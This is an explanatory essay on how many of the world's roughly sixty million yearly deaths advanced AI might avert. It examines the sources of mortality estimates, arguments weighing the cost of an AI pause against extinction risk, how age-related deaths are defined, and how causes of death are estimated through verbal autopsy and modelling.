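# How many of the world's sixty million yearly deaths could advanced AI avert?

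## The sixty million figure and how arguments about AI delay use it

About sixty million people die each year, roughly seven in every thousand. Medicine and public health have lowered the risk of dying at any given age for decades, and many people who work on artificial intelligence expect AI to lower it much faster by doing the biological and medical research that human scientists now do slowly. Some of them also think that AI this capable could escape human control and kill everyone. People therefore disagree about whether governments and companies should slow its development, with one side pointing to the deaths AI might cause and the other to the deaths it might prevent by coming sooner.

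The second quantity is the delay cost, meaning the additional deaths, or the years of life lost, because advanced AI arrives a given time later. "Advanced AI" here means AI that can do most research work at least as well as human experts. Several writers in the dispute have in mind superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. They often estimate the delay cost from the simplest number available, multiplying the total of about sixty million yearly deaths from all causes by the length of the delay.

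### Where the number comes from

The sixty million figure, like every world total, comes from a model, because many countries register only a fraction of their deaths. The totals that people cite come from three long-running projects.

The most detailed is the Global Burden of Disease study, which a network of researchers runs from the University of Washington. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025), from the study's latest round, puts the total for 2023 at 60.04 million, with an uncertainty interval of 59.0 to 61.2 million. To get the interval, the researchers draw 250 versions of the estimate from their model and drop the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. They assign each death one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it, so the deaths from each cause add up to the total. If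 lung cancer leads to a fatal pneumonia, the death counts under lung cancer.

The United Nations, like demographers generally, estimates deaths from the size of populations. Two censuses taken ten years apart show how much each group of people born in the same years has shrunk, and deaths and migration have to account for the loss. The current UN estimates are in UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which draws on 1,910 censuses and covers 237 countries and areas, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary by the sustainable-development think tank IISD. No newer edition exists yet. In October 2026 the UN Population Division still presented the 2024 edition as its flagship report, and Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, a set of slides for a UN meeting, gives mid-2027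 as the expected date of the next.

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the third set, the Global Health Estimates, and released a new edition in 2026 covering 2000 to 2023. *Public health round-up* (2026), a news column in the WHO's journal, uses it to report a world life expectancy of 73.3 years in 2023 and to attribute 74 per cent of that year's deaths to noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer. The column gives no count of deaths. Life expectancy is the average age newborns would reach if today's death rates at each age applied throughout their lives, so it describes present conditions and is not a forecast.

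People in the AI debate cite a total of 63 million deaths a year, which they take from the website Our World in Data. The figure is most likely the UN's own, since Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) announced that the site had moved all its population datasets to the UN's 2024 edition. It lies above the top of the Global Burden of Disease interval. Part of the gap may arise because the Global Burden of Disease estimate of 60.04 million is for 2023 and the yearly total is climbing. The rest would have to come from the models, which start from different records and fill the holes in them differently. The interval around 60.04 million covers only the uncertainty within one model, not the difference between models. Still, a disagreement of about five per cent is small beside the other uncertainties in calculating how many deaths a delay to AI would cause,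 and "about sixty million" is a fair summary.

### Why the total keeps rising

The yearly number of deaths is growing while the risk of death falls. A death rate is the number of deaths in a year divided by the population, usually expressed per 100,000 people. Since old people die at far higher rates than young ones, demographers also compute an age-standardised rate, which holds the mix of ages fixed. Naghavi and colleagues find that this rate fell from 1,009 per 100,000 in 2000 to 701.5 in 2023, a drop of 30.5 per cent. Over the same years the number of deaths rose by 18.3 per cent, from 50.7 million to 60.0 million, because there were more people and more of them had reached the ages at which most deaths occur.

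Population growth and ageing are both expected to continue for decades. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The number of people aged 65 or over should double in the next thirty years, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Common Messages on Demographic Change* (2026). In circulating figures attributed to Our World in Data, yearly deaths reach about 74 million by 2035.

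A projection of this kind already includes the expected progress of ordinary medicine. Engelman points out that all such projections assume life expectancy will keep improving and describe a future without surprises. The covid pandemic was a surprise, and by Naghavi and colleagues' count, deaths rose from 55.2 million in 2019 to 65.9 million in 2021, an increase that no demographer had projected a few years earlier.

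The measure "years of life lost" weights each death by the further years a person of that age could have expected to live, so a child's death counts for many times as much as a ninety-year-old's. The world total fell by 12.1 per cent between 2000 and 2023, from 2.06 billion years to 1.81 billion, even though the number of deaths grew. The average loss per death therefore fell from about 41 years to about 30.

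### From a death toll to an argument about delay

In a 2003 essay on what is lost by delaying technology, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered both future people and people now alive. Most of the essay is about future people. Bostrom argued that if what matters is the number of good lives that will ever be lived, safety is far more important than speed, and cutting the risk of human extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Near the end he considered someone who cares only about people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. For that person, extinction is bad because it cuts existing lives short, by some forty years on average across the six billion people then alive. Bostrom ranked this loss roughly alongside world poverty, hunger and disease. If technology might also extend those lives greatly, delay does serious harm, because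 people who die waiting never benefit. Someone with this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The essay gave no yearly figure for the risk of dying of old age.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) responds to the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book calls for a global ban on building advanced AI. It takes the viewpoint of existing people throughout. Bostrom writes that on the path without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day "of disease, aging, and other tragedies". That comes to about 62 million a year, which is roughly all of the world's yearly deaths. He uses the number to show that forgoing AI is dangerous too, but his analysis relies on a separate model, in which successful superintelligence cuts the death rate to that of a healthy twenty-year-old.

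Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, used the yearly total to calculate how many deaths would result from delaying AI. He was arguing with someone who had written that a one per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, along with a smaller chance from biology, is enough to justify making such risks a priority. For the sake of argument, Barnett accepted a two per cent risk and made what he considered the generous assumption that a ten-year pause in AI development would halve it. His calculation follows.

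1. About 63 million people die each year now, and about 74 million will die in 2035, so take 68 million a year as typical of the decade.
2. Suppose that medical progress driven by AI could have saved all of them.
3. Ten years of pause then cost 10 × 68 million = 680 million lives.
4. Out of some 8.2 billion people, that is 8.3 per cent of humanity.
5. The pause lowers the risk of everyone dying from two per cent to one, which is worth one per cent of humanity in expectation.

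An 8.3 per cent loss against a one per cent gain makes the pause look like a very bad choice. Barnett added that even a two-year pause with the same effect on the risk would lose more than it gained. Two years at 68 million deaths a year come to 136 million, or 1.7 per cent. He judged the 680 million deaths to be more than the combined toll of the two world wars, the Mongol conquests and three of the bloodiest upheavals in Chinese history. But he concluded only that, under typical assumptions, the interests of people now alive do not clearly favour pausing.

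Barnett anticipated the objection to the comparison with wars that most of his 680 million would die old. He replied that deaths from old age are comparable to deaths in war, counted in years of life lost, if AI-driven medicine is likely to lengthen the human lifespan greatly. A conscript killed at twenty loses something like fifty or sixty years, while a person who dies at eighty-five loses perhaps six at today's death rates. The two losses are similar only if the eighty-five-year-old could have lived decades longer, which would require AI to treat ageing itself in people who are already old. Curing one disease at a time would not be enough, since at that age another usually follows soon.

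Counting deaths can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose AI were certain to kill everyone and a pause only delayed this by ten years. A simple count would attribute about 600 million extra deaths to the pause, because people would keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime and AI would still kill eight billion people at the end. But the pause would also add roughly 80 billion years of life, and almost anyone offered the choice would take the extra ten years.

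### What the multiplication takes for granted

Barnett explicitly presented his main assumption as a supposition. But multiplying the sixty million figure by the length of a delay requires at least four assumptions, and they fail in different ways.

The first assumption is that every death can be averted. The 68 million deaths include drownings, murders, and the deaths of 95-year-olds whose organs fail one after another. New science may help in each of these cases, but nobody has shown that it could prevent them all.

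The multiplication also assumes that cures arrive at once, with no years of laboratory work, clinical trials and manufacturing first. Adding that lag does not by itself reduce the total, because a ten-year pause delays every cure by ten years whenever the cures begin. But the lag moves the loss into later decades and onto different people, many of whom are now young or unborn, and it gives ordinary medicine time to find some of the cures first. This matters a good deal to an argument made on behalf of people alive today.

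The cures also have to reach everyone, which existing medicine does not. By Naghavi and colleagues' figures, about 908,000 of the roughly one million people without HIV who died of tuberculosis in 2023 had strains that standard drugs can treat. A better drug saves such a patient only if it reaches them when the old one did not, and the obstacles (distance, cost, a late or missed diagnosis) mostly have little to do with chemistry.

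Finally, the argument holds only if nothing else would prevent the deaths in the meantime. The UN's projections already assume that death rates keep falling, so subtracting that progress from the 68 million would count it twice. But they do not include a deliberate effort to do better than the trend, such as a large programme to deliver existing vaccines and drugs. They also do not establish what a pause would stop. Barnett's opponent in the exchange expected that some policy could achieve many of the benefits of a pause while leaving room for much better biotechnology research. If so, some medical progress would continue during the pause, and the pause would lead to fewer deaths.

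All of this affects the argument because its conclusion depends on a single rate. At 68 million deaths a year, 0.83 per cent of humanity dies during each year of delay, so on Barnett's terms a pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.83 percentage points for every year it lasts. His opponent accepted a threshold of about one point a year for anyone who gives no weight to future generations, but expected a pause to do notably better. Neither disputed the 68 million, although the threshold is proportional to the share of those deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. If the share is a half, a pause has to cut the risk by only about 0.4 points a year to be worthwhile, and if it is a tenth, by less than 0.1.

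## What people die of, and at what age

Whether a new medicine could have prevented a death depends on what the person died of and how old they were. The Global Burden of Disease study sorts deaths by underlying cause into three broad groups, which it divides into 292 causes. The first group, called communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes, covers infections, malnutrition, and conditions arising in pregnancy, childbirth or the first weeks of life. The second covers noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. The third covers injuries, whether accidental or deliberate.

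The table gives the 2023 counts from Naghavi and colleagues. Its last column divides the years of life lost to each cause by the number of deaths, which gives a rough idea of how young people were when they died. The study measures lost years against the lowest death rate that any country achieves at each age, so a newborn's death counts as about ninety lost years.

| Cause | Deaths (millions) | Share of all deaths | Years lost per death |
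|---|---|---|---|
| **Communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional** | **10.33** | **17.2%** | **54** |
| Lower respiratory infections (mostly pneumonia) | 2.50 | 4.2% | 39 |
| Neonatal disorders | 1.63 | 2.7% | 90 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.11 | 1.8% | 45 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.01 | 1.7% | 37 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.83 | 1.4% | 49 |
| Covid-19 | 0.80 | 1.3% | 24 |
| Malaria | 0.67 | 1.1% | 73 |
| Others in this group | 1.78 | 3.0% | 63 |
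| **Noncommunicable diseases** | **44.84** | **74.7%** | **23** |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.91 | 14.8% | 20 |
| Stroke | 6.79 | 11.3% | 21 |
| Other heart and artery diseases | 3.46 | 5.8% | 21 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 10.57 | 17.6% | 25 |
| Others, including diabetes, dementia and chronic lung, liver and kidney disease | 15.12 | 25.2% | 25 |
| **Injuries** | **4.87** | **8.1%** | **45** |
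| **All causes** | **60.04** | **100%** | **30** |

The rows for "others" and the total for injuries come from subtraction. Some counts are much less certain than others. The interval for malaria, for example, runs from 0.26 to 1.26 million deaths. Smoking, high blood pressure and air pollution have no rows because they are risk factors, which kill through the diseases listed. A row for smoking would count many lung cancer deaths twice.

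Noncommunicable diseases cause three in four deaths, and the WHO's Global Health Estimates give almost the same share, 74 per cent. The two sources differ more for 2000, when the share was 58 per cent according to the WHO figures in *Public health round-up* and 61 per cent by Naghavi and colleagues' counts. The share has grown quickly since then for two reasons. Deaths from infections, childbirth and malnutrition fell from 15.1 million to 10.3 million, and deaths from noncommunicable diseases rose from 31.1 million to 44.8 million because the world had more people and more old people. The age-standardised death rate from noncommunicable diseases fell by 24 per cent over the same period. Even in low-income countries, communicable diseases now cause less than half of all deaths, for the first time in the WHO's estimates.

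Heart and artery diseases account for nearly a third of the world's deaths. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart muscle of blood, is the largest single cause of death. Strokes caused by bleeding in or around the brain kill slightly more people (3.5 million a year) than strokes caused by clots (3.3 million). Cancer deaths are spread much more widely across different diseases. Lung cancer kills 2.0 million people a year, cancer of the colon and rectum 1.1 million and stomach cancer 0.9 million, and no other cancer reaches 0.8 million. A cure for lung cancer would therefore affect about 3.4 per cent of the world's deaths, and a cure for any other single cancer less than 2 per cent.

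Tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, the infections that get the most attention from global health funders, together kill about 2.5 million people a year, the same number as pneumonia and the other lower respiratory infections. But they kill young people. The average malaria death takes away 73 years of life and the average heart disease death 20, so preventing a malaria death saves more than three times as many years.

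### Ages at death

In 2023, 4.67 million children under five died, about 8 per cent of all deaths, according to the study's companion paper on deaths by age, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates*. Another 872,000 people died between the ages of 5 and 14, half as many as in 1990. The remaining 54.5 million or so died at 15 or older.

About 30 million people, or half of the total, probably died at 70 or over. Naghavi and colleagues put the mean age at death at 63.4 years, and leaving out children under 15 raises it to just under 70. If people who died between 15 and 69 were 54 on average, and those who died later were 82, then about 56 per cent of the 54.5 million who died at 15 or older must have been 70 or over, or 30.5 million people. Changing either assumed average by two years changes this estimate by about two million. That leaves roughly 25 million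 deaths between the ages of 5 and 69.

A similar calculation, using years of life lost instead of ages, splits deaths from noncommunicable diseases at age 70. People who die of these diseases lose 23 years of life on average. If those who die at 70 or over lose 12 years and those who die earlier lose 38, then 43 per cent of the 44.8 million deaths came before 70. That is about 19 million, leaving 26 million at 70 or over. Assuming 35 years for the earlier deaths instead of 38 gives 22 million deaths before 70, and assuming 40 gives 18 million. The WHO's figure for noncommunicable deaths before 70 is 18 million for 2021, at the low end of this range, so 19 million seems a reasonable central value.

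The mean age at death has risen fast, from 46.8 years in 1990. It is about ten years below world life expectancy because, unlike life expectancy, it depends heavily on how many people of each age are alive. A population with many children has many child deaths even if each child's risk is modest.

The same effect exaggerates the differences between regions. In high-income countries women die at 80.9 on average and men at 74.8. In sub-Saharan Africa the averages are 38.0 and 35.6. The African averages combine a very large number of infant deaths with the deaths of much older adults, so they don't show a typical age at death. To separate the effect of a region's age structure from that of its death rates, Naghavi and colleagues calculated the mean age at death each region would have if worldwide death rates applied to its population. Africans who died of noncommunicable diseases were younger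 on average than this calculation predicted. So the region's young population explains only part of the gap, and Africans with heart disease or cancer also die of it earlier in life than people elsewhere.

### What counts as an age-related death

Much of the argument about delaying AI depends on deaths from ageing, which existing medicine has done least to prevent. No cause-of-death table lists ageing, so anyone who estimates the number has to choose which deaths to count. That choice changes the total by well over ten million deaths a year.

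The simplest rule is to pick an age and count everyone who dies after it. Counting from age 70 gives about 30 million deaths, half of the yearly total, and counting from 60 or 65 would add several million more. But people age at different rates. Chang, Skirbekk and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring population ageing*, calculated how much illness and early death from age-related diseases people carry at each age, and took the average 65-year-old worldwide as their reference. People in Japan reach that level at 76, and people in Papua New Guinea reach it at about 46. An age limit also excludes a man who dies of a heart attack at 55 and includes a woman who dies at 75 in a car crash that would have killed someone of any age.

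Chang and colleagues used a different rule. From 293 diseases and injuries, they kept those whose incidence (the rate of new cases) rises quadratically with age among adults aged 25 and over, meaning that the curve bends upward. Most of the 92 that qualified are unsurprising, such as ischaemic heart disease, most cancers, dementia and chronic lung disease, but they also include diarrhoeal diseases, pneumonia, falls and drowning. Type 2 diabetes did not qualify and appears only in a sensitivity analysis. Together the 92 made up 51.3 per cent of the adult burden of disease in 2017. This burden combines years lost to early death with years spent in illness, so the percentage is not a share of deaths.

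Matching their list to the 2023 counts gives a total of roughly 35 to 40 million deaths. The heart and artery diseases on the list killed about 18 million people, the cancers nearly 10 million, and pneumonia, diarrhoea and encephalitis 3.7 million, or about 32 million in all. Chronic lung disease, dementia, most kidney disease and falls are also on the list and may add seven or eight million. The total leaves out about a million child deaths from infections because the rule covers only adults.

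*Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* groups diseases by when in life they do their harm and finds four clusters: infant, early-adult, later-adult and ageing-related. The ageing-related cluster is the largest part of the world's disease burden, and even in a low-income country, a newborn can expect it to cause more ill health over a lifetime than any other cluster. Some diseases that Chang and colleagues would call age-related may belong to the later-adult cluster, so statistical sorting need not produce a single age-related class. The boundary between the two clusters depends on the statistics.

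The broadest rule counts every death to which biological ageing contributed. Death rates rise with age in a regular way, which the Gompertz model describes as a constant percentage increase for every year of life:

m(x) = m₀ · e^(bx)

Here m(x) is the death rate at age x, and b sets how steeply it rises with age. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* fitted the model to separate causes and found that in 2020 the rates for heart and artery disease and for cancer both rose by about 10 per cent per year of age. At that pace the rate doubles about every seven years, and an eighty-year-old has nearly 120 times the risk of a thirty-year-old. The rate for infections rises less steeply with age, though more steeply than it did in 1955.

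Noncommunicable diseases killed 63 of every 100,000 people aged 30 to 34 worldwide in 2021, and 22,956 of every 100,000 aged 95 and over, according to *Burden and temporal trends of non-communicable diseases from 1990 to 2021*. If everyone died of these diseases at the rate for people aged 30 to 34, they would cause about five million deaths a year instead of 44.8 million, so the rise in risk with age accounts for about 40 million. Another four or five million people died at 70 or over from infections and injuries, and frailty played some part in most of those deaths. Including them brings the total close to 45 million, or three quarters of all deaths.

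This rule probably attributes too much to ageing. An eighty-year-old has had fifty more years than a thirty-year-old to smoke, eat salt and breathe dirty air, and she grew up when childhood infections were more common. Some of the 120-fold difference comes from that history, and better public health could have prevented that part without slowing ageing.

### Where "two thirds" comes from

People who campaign for research on ageing often say that ageing causes two thirds of all deaths, or 100,000 a day. The claim is most closely associated with Aubrey de Grey, a British gerontologist who has argued since the early 2000s that medicine should repair the damage of ageing directly. He started from about 150,000 deaths a day worldwide and attributed 100,000 of them to ageing because they had causes that seldom kill the young. His figure equals 36.5 million deaths a year. About 164,000 people now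 die each day, so two thirds would be about 110,000 a day, or 40 million a year.

The two-thirds figure is a fairly good count of the deaths in which age matters. It is at the top of the range from Chang and colleagues' list and somewhat below the broadest count. But it is about ten million higher than the number of people who die at 70 or over, so fewer than two thirds of the dead are very old.

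*Partial cellular reprogramming*, a review of a technique for making old cells behave like young ones, reaches the same fraction by a method that works less well. It says that heart and artery disease, cancer, respiratory disease and diabetes together account for more than two thirds of deaths. In the 2023 counts, the first two caused 29.7 million deaths, so respiratory disease and diabetes would have to add another 10.3 million to reach two thirds. Even if respiratory disease includes the 2.5 million deaths from pneumonia and similar infections, the other 7.8 million would have to come from the remaining 15.1 million deaths, which also include those from dementia, liver disease, kidney disease and everything else. That looks like too many. The total also includes people who died of cancer at 30, whom few would describe as dying of old age.

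*Population ageing and mortality during 1990–2017* estimates a different quantity with a similar name, the additional deaths that occurred because old people came to make up a larger share of populations. The estimate would be zero in a country whose mix of ages never changed, even if everyone there died of heart failure at ninety.

### Two cases that fit badly

A woman of 85 who catches pneumonia and dies within a week is past any age limit, and pneumonia is on Chang and colleagues' list. Ageing contributes to her death, since older people have weaker immune responses and cough less effectively. Yet her underlying cause of death is an infection, so the study counts her among the 2.5 million deaths from lower respiratory infections, alongside babies of six months. If the pneumonia had followed from advanced dementia, the underlying cause would be dementia and her death would be counted under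 noncommunicable diseases. Two people with the same final illness can therefore end up in different groups, depending on which condition a doctor or statistical model identifies as the underlying cause.

If a man of 80 trips on a stair, breaks his hip and dies in hospital a month later, the study counts his death as an injury, because the fall started the chain of events. But a man of 30 would probably have got up from the same fall with a bruise. Thin bones, poor balance and slow healing turned the older man's accident into a death, and all of the rules for age-related deaths include him. Either a handrail or a drug that strengthened his bones might have saved him.

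Cases like these make it easy to count the same people twice. Adding the lives saved by curing infections to those saved by treating ageing would count the woman of 85 in both totals. Calculating the harm from delay requires groups that do not overlap. Sorting deaths by underlying cause provides them, because each death has only one.

### Four groups that do not overlap

Sorting first by underlying cause, and then splitting only the noncommunicable diseases by age, puts every death in exactly one row.

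| Group | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Share of deaths | Share of years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes, all ages | 10.3 | 17% | 31% |
| Injuries, all ages | 4.9 | 8% | 12% |
| Noncommunicable disease before 70 | about 19 | about 32% | about 40% |
| Noncommunicable disease at 70 and over | about 26 | about 43% | about 17% |

The woman with pneumonia belongs in the top row and the man who fell belongs with the injuries, whatever part their age played. Separating a heart attack at 69 from one at 70 is a convention with no biological meaning. Naghavi and colleagues note that many studies now call a death before 70 premature, although their own framework uses that term for any death before the standard life expectancy. The cutoff is useful because curing a single disease gains an old person fewer years than a younger person.

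People who died of noncommunicable disease at 70 or over are the largest group by number of deaths, at 26 million, but the third largest by years of life lost. They account for about a sixth of the years lost worldwide, assuming each would otherwise have lived about twelve more years. That assumption is based on current lifespans, and if medicine could slow or reverse ageing, this group's share would grow faster than any other's.

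The row for noncommunicable disease before 70 is the most mixed. Most of the people in it were middle-aged, but it also includes babies born with malformed hearts. Children under five die of noncommunicable diseases at a higher rate than adults in their early thirties (97 per 100,000 against 63). Over four fifths of deaths from these diseases before 70 occur in low- and middle-income countries, according to *Recent trends of non-communicable diseases in Cambodia*. Those countries have roughly the same share of the world's population, so the figure alone does not show that their people are at higher risk.

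## How well causes of death are known where few deaths are registered

In rich countries a doctor certifies the cause of nearly every death and a civil registry records it. In much of Africa and South Asia most families don't report deaths to any government office. A 2021 WHO review of national health data estimated that governments register about six in ten of the world's deaths, but only about one in ten in the WHO's African region.

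Doctors certify the cause of even fewer deaths. According to *Reliable direct measurement of causes of death in low- and middle-income countries* (Jha, 2014), 115 countries reported deaths to the WHO around 2005, but only 64 had good registration with certified causes. Another 75 countries, including about nine in ten African countries, had sent no data on causes for any year after 1990. Data were scarcest for child deaths, with information on cause for about 3 per cent worldwide. Coverage has improved since, but registration grows slowly, because most people in poor countries die at home and their relatives seldom have a pension, an insurance policy or an enforceable inheritance to claim. It was slow in the United States too, where some states did not register every death until the 1970s.

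### One death in a village

Suppose a woman of 45 in rural Mozambique develops a fever and dies at home ten days later. No doctor saw her and nobody registers her death. Her death is still included in the sixty million, because demographers estimate total deaths from censuses and household surveys, but they do not know what killed her.

A few countries send interviewers to a sample of households to find out why people died. In Mozambique they followed up more than 11,000 deaths that families had reported in a census. If the woman's household is in the sample, an interviewer conducts a verbal autopsy, a structured conversation with a relative or carer about her final illness. *Estimating causes of death where there is no medical certification* (Chandramohan, Fottrell and colleagues, 2022) describes the WHO's current questionnaire. It starts with the family's own account and then covers up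 to 179 items for an adult, including symptoms, how long they lasted and what care the person received. With the previous version, the median interview about an adult took 32 minutes.

Somebody then has to choose a cause. Under the WHO's 2007 standard, three doctors read the interview separately and the cause stands if two of them agree. Few countries can afford that for routine use, so large programmes rely on software. The most common program, InterVA, applies Bayes' theorem. In outline, it scores each cause by multiplying how common the cause is by how often each reported symptom appears in people who die of it:

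P(cause | symptoms) ∝ P(cause) × P(symptom 1 | cause) × P(symptom 2 | cause) × …

The symptom probabilities come from epidemiological evidence and doctors' judgement. The user also tells the program whether malaria and HIV are common locally, which can decide the result. In an invented example, malaria causes 10 per cent of local deaths and pneumonia 20 per cent, and chills occur in 80 per cent of malaria deaths and 30 per cent of pneumonia deaths. A report of chills then gives malaria a score of 0.08 and pneumonia 0.06, so the program chooses malaria. If malaria causes only 1 per cent of local deaths, its score falls to 0.008, and the program attributes the same death to pneumonia.

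The programs also differ in the evidence they use. InterVA gives no weight to a relative's statement that the woman did not cough, while a related program, InSilicoVA, does. A third, SmartVA, bases its symptom scores on deaths in six hospitals in three countries. Few of those deaths occurred in Africa and very few involved malaria, so the scores may fit a Mozambican village poorly.

### From the interview to the global table

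The Global Burden of Disease researchers pool such interviews with death certificates, cancer registries, police reports and other records. Certificates are flawed too, because a doctor may write "senility", "heart failure" or "sepsis", none of which is an underlying cause. Researchers call these entries garbage codes. Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Public health utility of cause of death data*, found that the vaguest of these codes were assigned to between 3.7 and 67.3 per cent of registered deaths in 2015, depending on the country.

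The researchers reassign garbage-coded deaths to likely underlying causes, partly by studying certificates that list several conditions and partly by dividing the deaths in proportion to causes already identified. They sort the codes into four classes by how vague each one is. Sepsis is in the vaguest class because it can follow malaria, diabetes or a car crash, so they spread sepsis deaths across infections, noncommunicable diseases and injuries. "Unspecified stroke" can only mean one of a few types of stroke. Reassignment can therefore move a death between those three broad groups only if its code is like sepsis.

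Some sources are too poor to repair. In *Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition*, the study's 2021 round, Naghavi, Ong and colleagues (2024) dropped any source that gave more than half its deaths one of the vaguer codes, or that recorded fewer than half of the deaths it should have. The completeness rule removed 142 country-years of data, each being one country's records for one year. Sources used in the previous round got five percentage points of leeway, so that they would not drop in and out of the study.

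A model then fills the gaps. For 209 of the 288 causes in that round, the researchers used a program that fits many regressions, each with a different combination of explanatory variables. Jha lists income per head, literacy and whether malaria is endemic among these variables. The program uses them to predict deaths in a country with no records from the pattern in countries that have them. It hides part of the data, checks how well each regression predicts the hidden part, and combines the regressions according to their performance.

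The researchers model each cause separately, so their estimates may not add up to the total number of deaths. As a last step, they scale the estimates to match the demographers' total. If the models give 105 deaths in an age group and the total is 100, the researchers reduce each cause by about 5 per cent. Because the total is fixed, any deaths the models wrongly assign to malaria reduce the estimates for other causes.

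Most likely no interviewer ever asked about the death of the woman in Mozambique, and her place in the table comes entirely from the model. Jha calculated that in the study's 2010 round, national surveys of causes covered about 60,000 deaths a year, half of them in India. The other 30,000 or so had to represent 25 million deaths in 110 countries outside China, India and Latin America, or about one representative record for every 850 deaths. The researchers had other records from those countries, such as hospital archives and mortuary statistics, but these cover only people who reached a hospital or a mortuary. They have added thousands of sources since 2010, so the ratio is probably better now.

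### Checking verbal autopsy against real autopsy

For decades researchers tested verbal autopsy mainly against doctors' diagnoses, which are often wrong. Menéndez, Quintó and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations to current methods to estimate cause of death*, instead compared InterVA with full autopsies of 316 people who died at the main hospital in Maputo, Mozambique's capital, between 2013 and 2015. An expert panel determined each cause of death from the organs, microscopy, laboratory tests for infection and the clinical notes. The sample included stillbirths, newborns, children, 91 maternal deaths and 112 other adults, and excluded deaths from trauma.

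The InterVA software and the panel agreed in 168 cases, or 53 per cent. InterVA identified a third of the malaria deaths and 36 per cent of the pneumonia deaths, but none of the seven tuberculosis deaths outside the HIV category. It attributed 26 maternal deaths to eclampsia (seizures caused by high blood pressure in pregnancy), but only four women had died of it.

Mistakes about individual deaths matter less for a global table if they cancel out, and some did. Autopsy found six malaria deaths among the people who died of infections. The software identified two of them and wrongly attributed five other infectious deaths to malaria, for a total of seven. But in other adults the errors did not cancel out, and the software undercounted both infections and cancer. It attributed 58 per cent of their deaths to infections and 4 per cent to cancer, compared with 71 and 14 per cent by autopsy.

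The study's limits could have made the software look either better or worse than it is. The symptoms came from clinical records, not from interviews with relatives, and the records lacked 43 of the program's 245 inputs. The patients had also died in a referral hospital, often after complicated illnesses, in a city where many adults have HIV. The results are a reason for caution about the software, but they don't reliably measure its error rate in villages.

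Few families in poor countries have access to full autopsies, and many would refuse one. Minimally invasive tissue sampling is a compromise that leaves the body almost unmarked. A technician uses needles to take small pieces of the lungs, liver, brain and other organs, along with blood and spinal fluid, for a laboratory to examine. The 2021 round of the Global Burden of Disease study accepted such results as data. But the technician has to reach the body soon after death, so the method works best near a hospital or an established research site and provides little information about people who die far from either.

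### The dispute over malaria in India

India's Million Death Study, which Jha leads with the Registrar General of India, is the largest verbal autopsy programme of its kind. Since 2002 its field staff have visited about a million randomly chosen homes, asked about every death and written down half a page of the family's account in the local language. At least two doctors independently assign a cause to each death. The programme costs less than two dollars per household, and nearly all households take part.

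In 2010 researchers on the Million Death Study estimated that malaria killed 205,000 people a year in India before the age of 70, about 120,000 of them between 15 and 69. The WHO's estimate was then 15,000 for all ages, including 10,000 after early childhood. The WHO had taken the number of malaria cases that clinics reported, adjusted it upwards, and multiplied it by the share of patients who die. Its officials objected that verbal autopsy cannot tell malaria from other fevers. The researchers replied that 86 per cent of the malaria deaths they had counted occurred outside any health facility, where clinics would not see them, and that the deaths clustered in the districts where malaria spreads most.

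The Indian study attributed 3.6 per cent of deaths between the ages of one month and 70 years to malaria. In Maputo, the InterVA software mislabelled 5 of the 186 deaths from other infections as malaria, or 2.7 per cent. A similar error rate across India could account for a large part of the 205,000 malaria deaths the study estimated, though Indian doctors reading interviews may do better or worse than InterVA. The estimated deaths clustered in districts where malaria is common, which is evidence against random error, but doctors who know it is common there may also be readier to diagnose it. The true number probably lies between the two estimates, since clinics miss deaths and the interviews count some deaths from other fevers as malaria.

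The disagreement also affects estimates for Africa. Jha notes that modellers partly used the Indian age pattern to estimate malaria deaths there, which may have led them to count too many adults and too few children. The Million Death Study sometimes gives the lower number. It put India's AIDS deaths in 2004 at about 100,000, when UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, had estimated 400,000.

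Most of this dispute does not affect how deaths are sorted into four groups. If a man thought to have died of malaria really died of typhoid or pneumonia, his death stays in the communicable group. But the dispute matters a great deal for estimating how many people a malaria vaccine could save.

Measles is a similar, current example. For 2023, Naghavi and colleagues estimate 144,000 measles deaths, while the WHO and the American Centers for Disease Control estimated about 107,500. The first estimate is about a third higher, but its uncertainty interval, 59,000 to 255,000, includes the second. Most measles deaths occur where few deaths are certified, and both teams have to infer how many infections occur and how many are fatal.

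### Critics and modellers

Jha's main complaint is that the models understate how uncertain their estimates are, because their uncertainty intervals come from rerunning the same simulation and miss the chance that the underlying records are wrong. The 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study gave diabetes deaths in Africa as narrow a range as in rich countries, despite the scarcity of African data. Two earlier versions put India's tuberculosis deaths at 950,000 for 2000 and 420,000 for 1998, a difference that no real change in the disease could explain. The models can also override observation. The Million Death Study found that more Indian women aged 30 to 69 die of cervical cancer than of breast cancer, but the Global Burden of Disease study estimated the reverse. Jha also worries that a complete table of estimates makes governments less willing to pay for real counts. He runs a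 rival method, but the discrepancies he cites do not depend on that.

The modellers reply that the raw data mislead too. Johnson and colleagues point out that no country registers deaths perfectly, and that doctors fill in certificates so differently that uncorrected figures cannot be compared across countries or years. They prefer correcting flawed data to discarding them. The team publishes its code and tests its regressions on data withheld from the fitting. This is a real safeguard where there are data to withhold, but it cannot show how well the program predicts deaths in a country that has no records.

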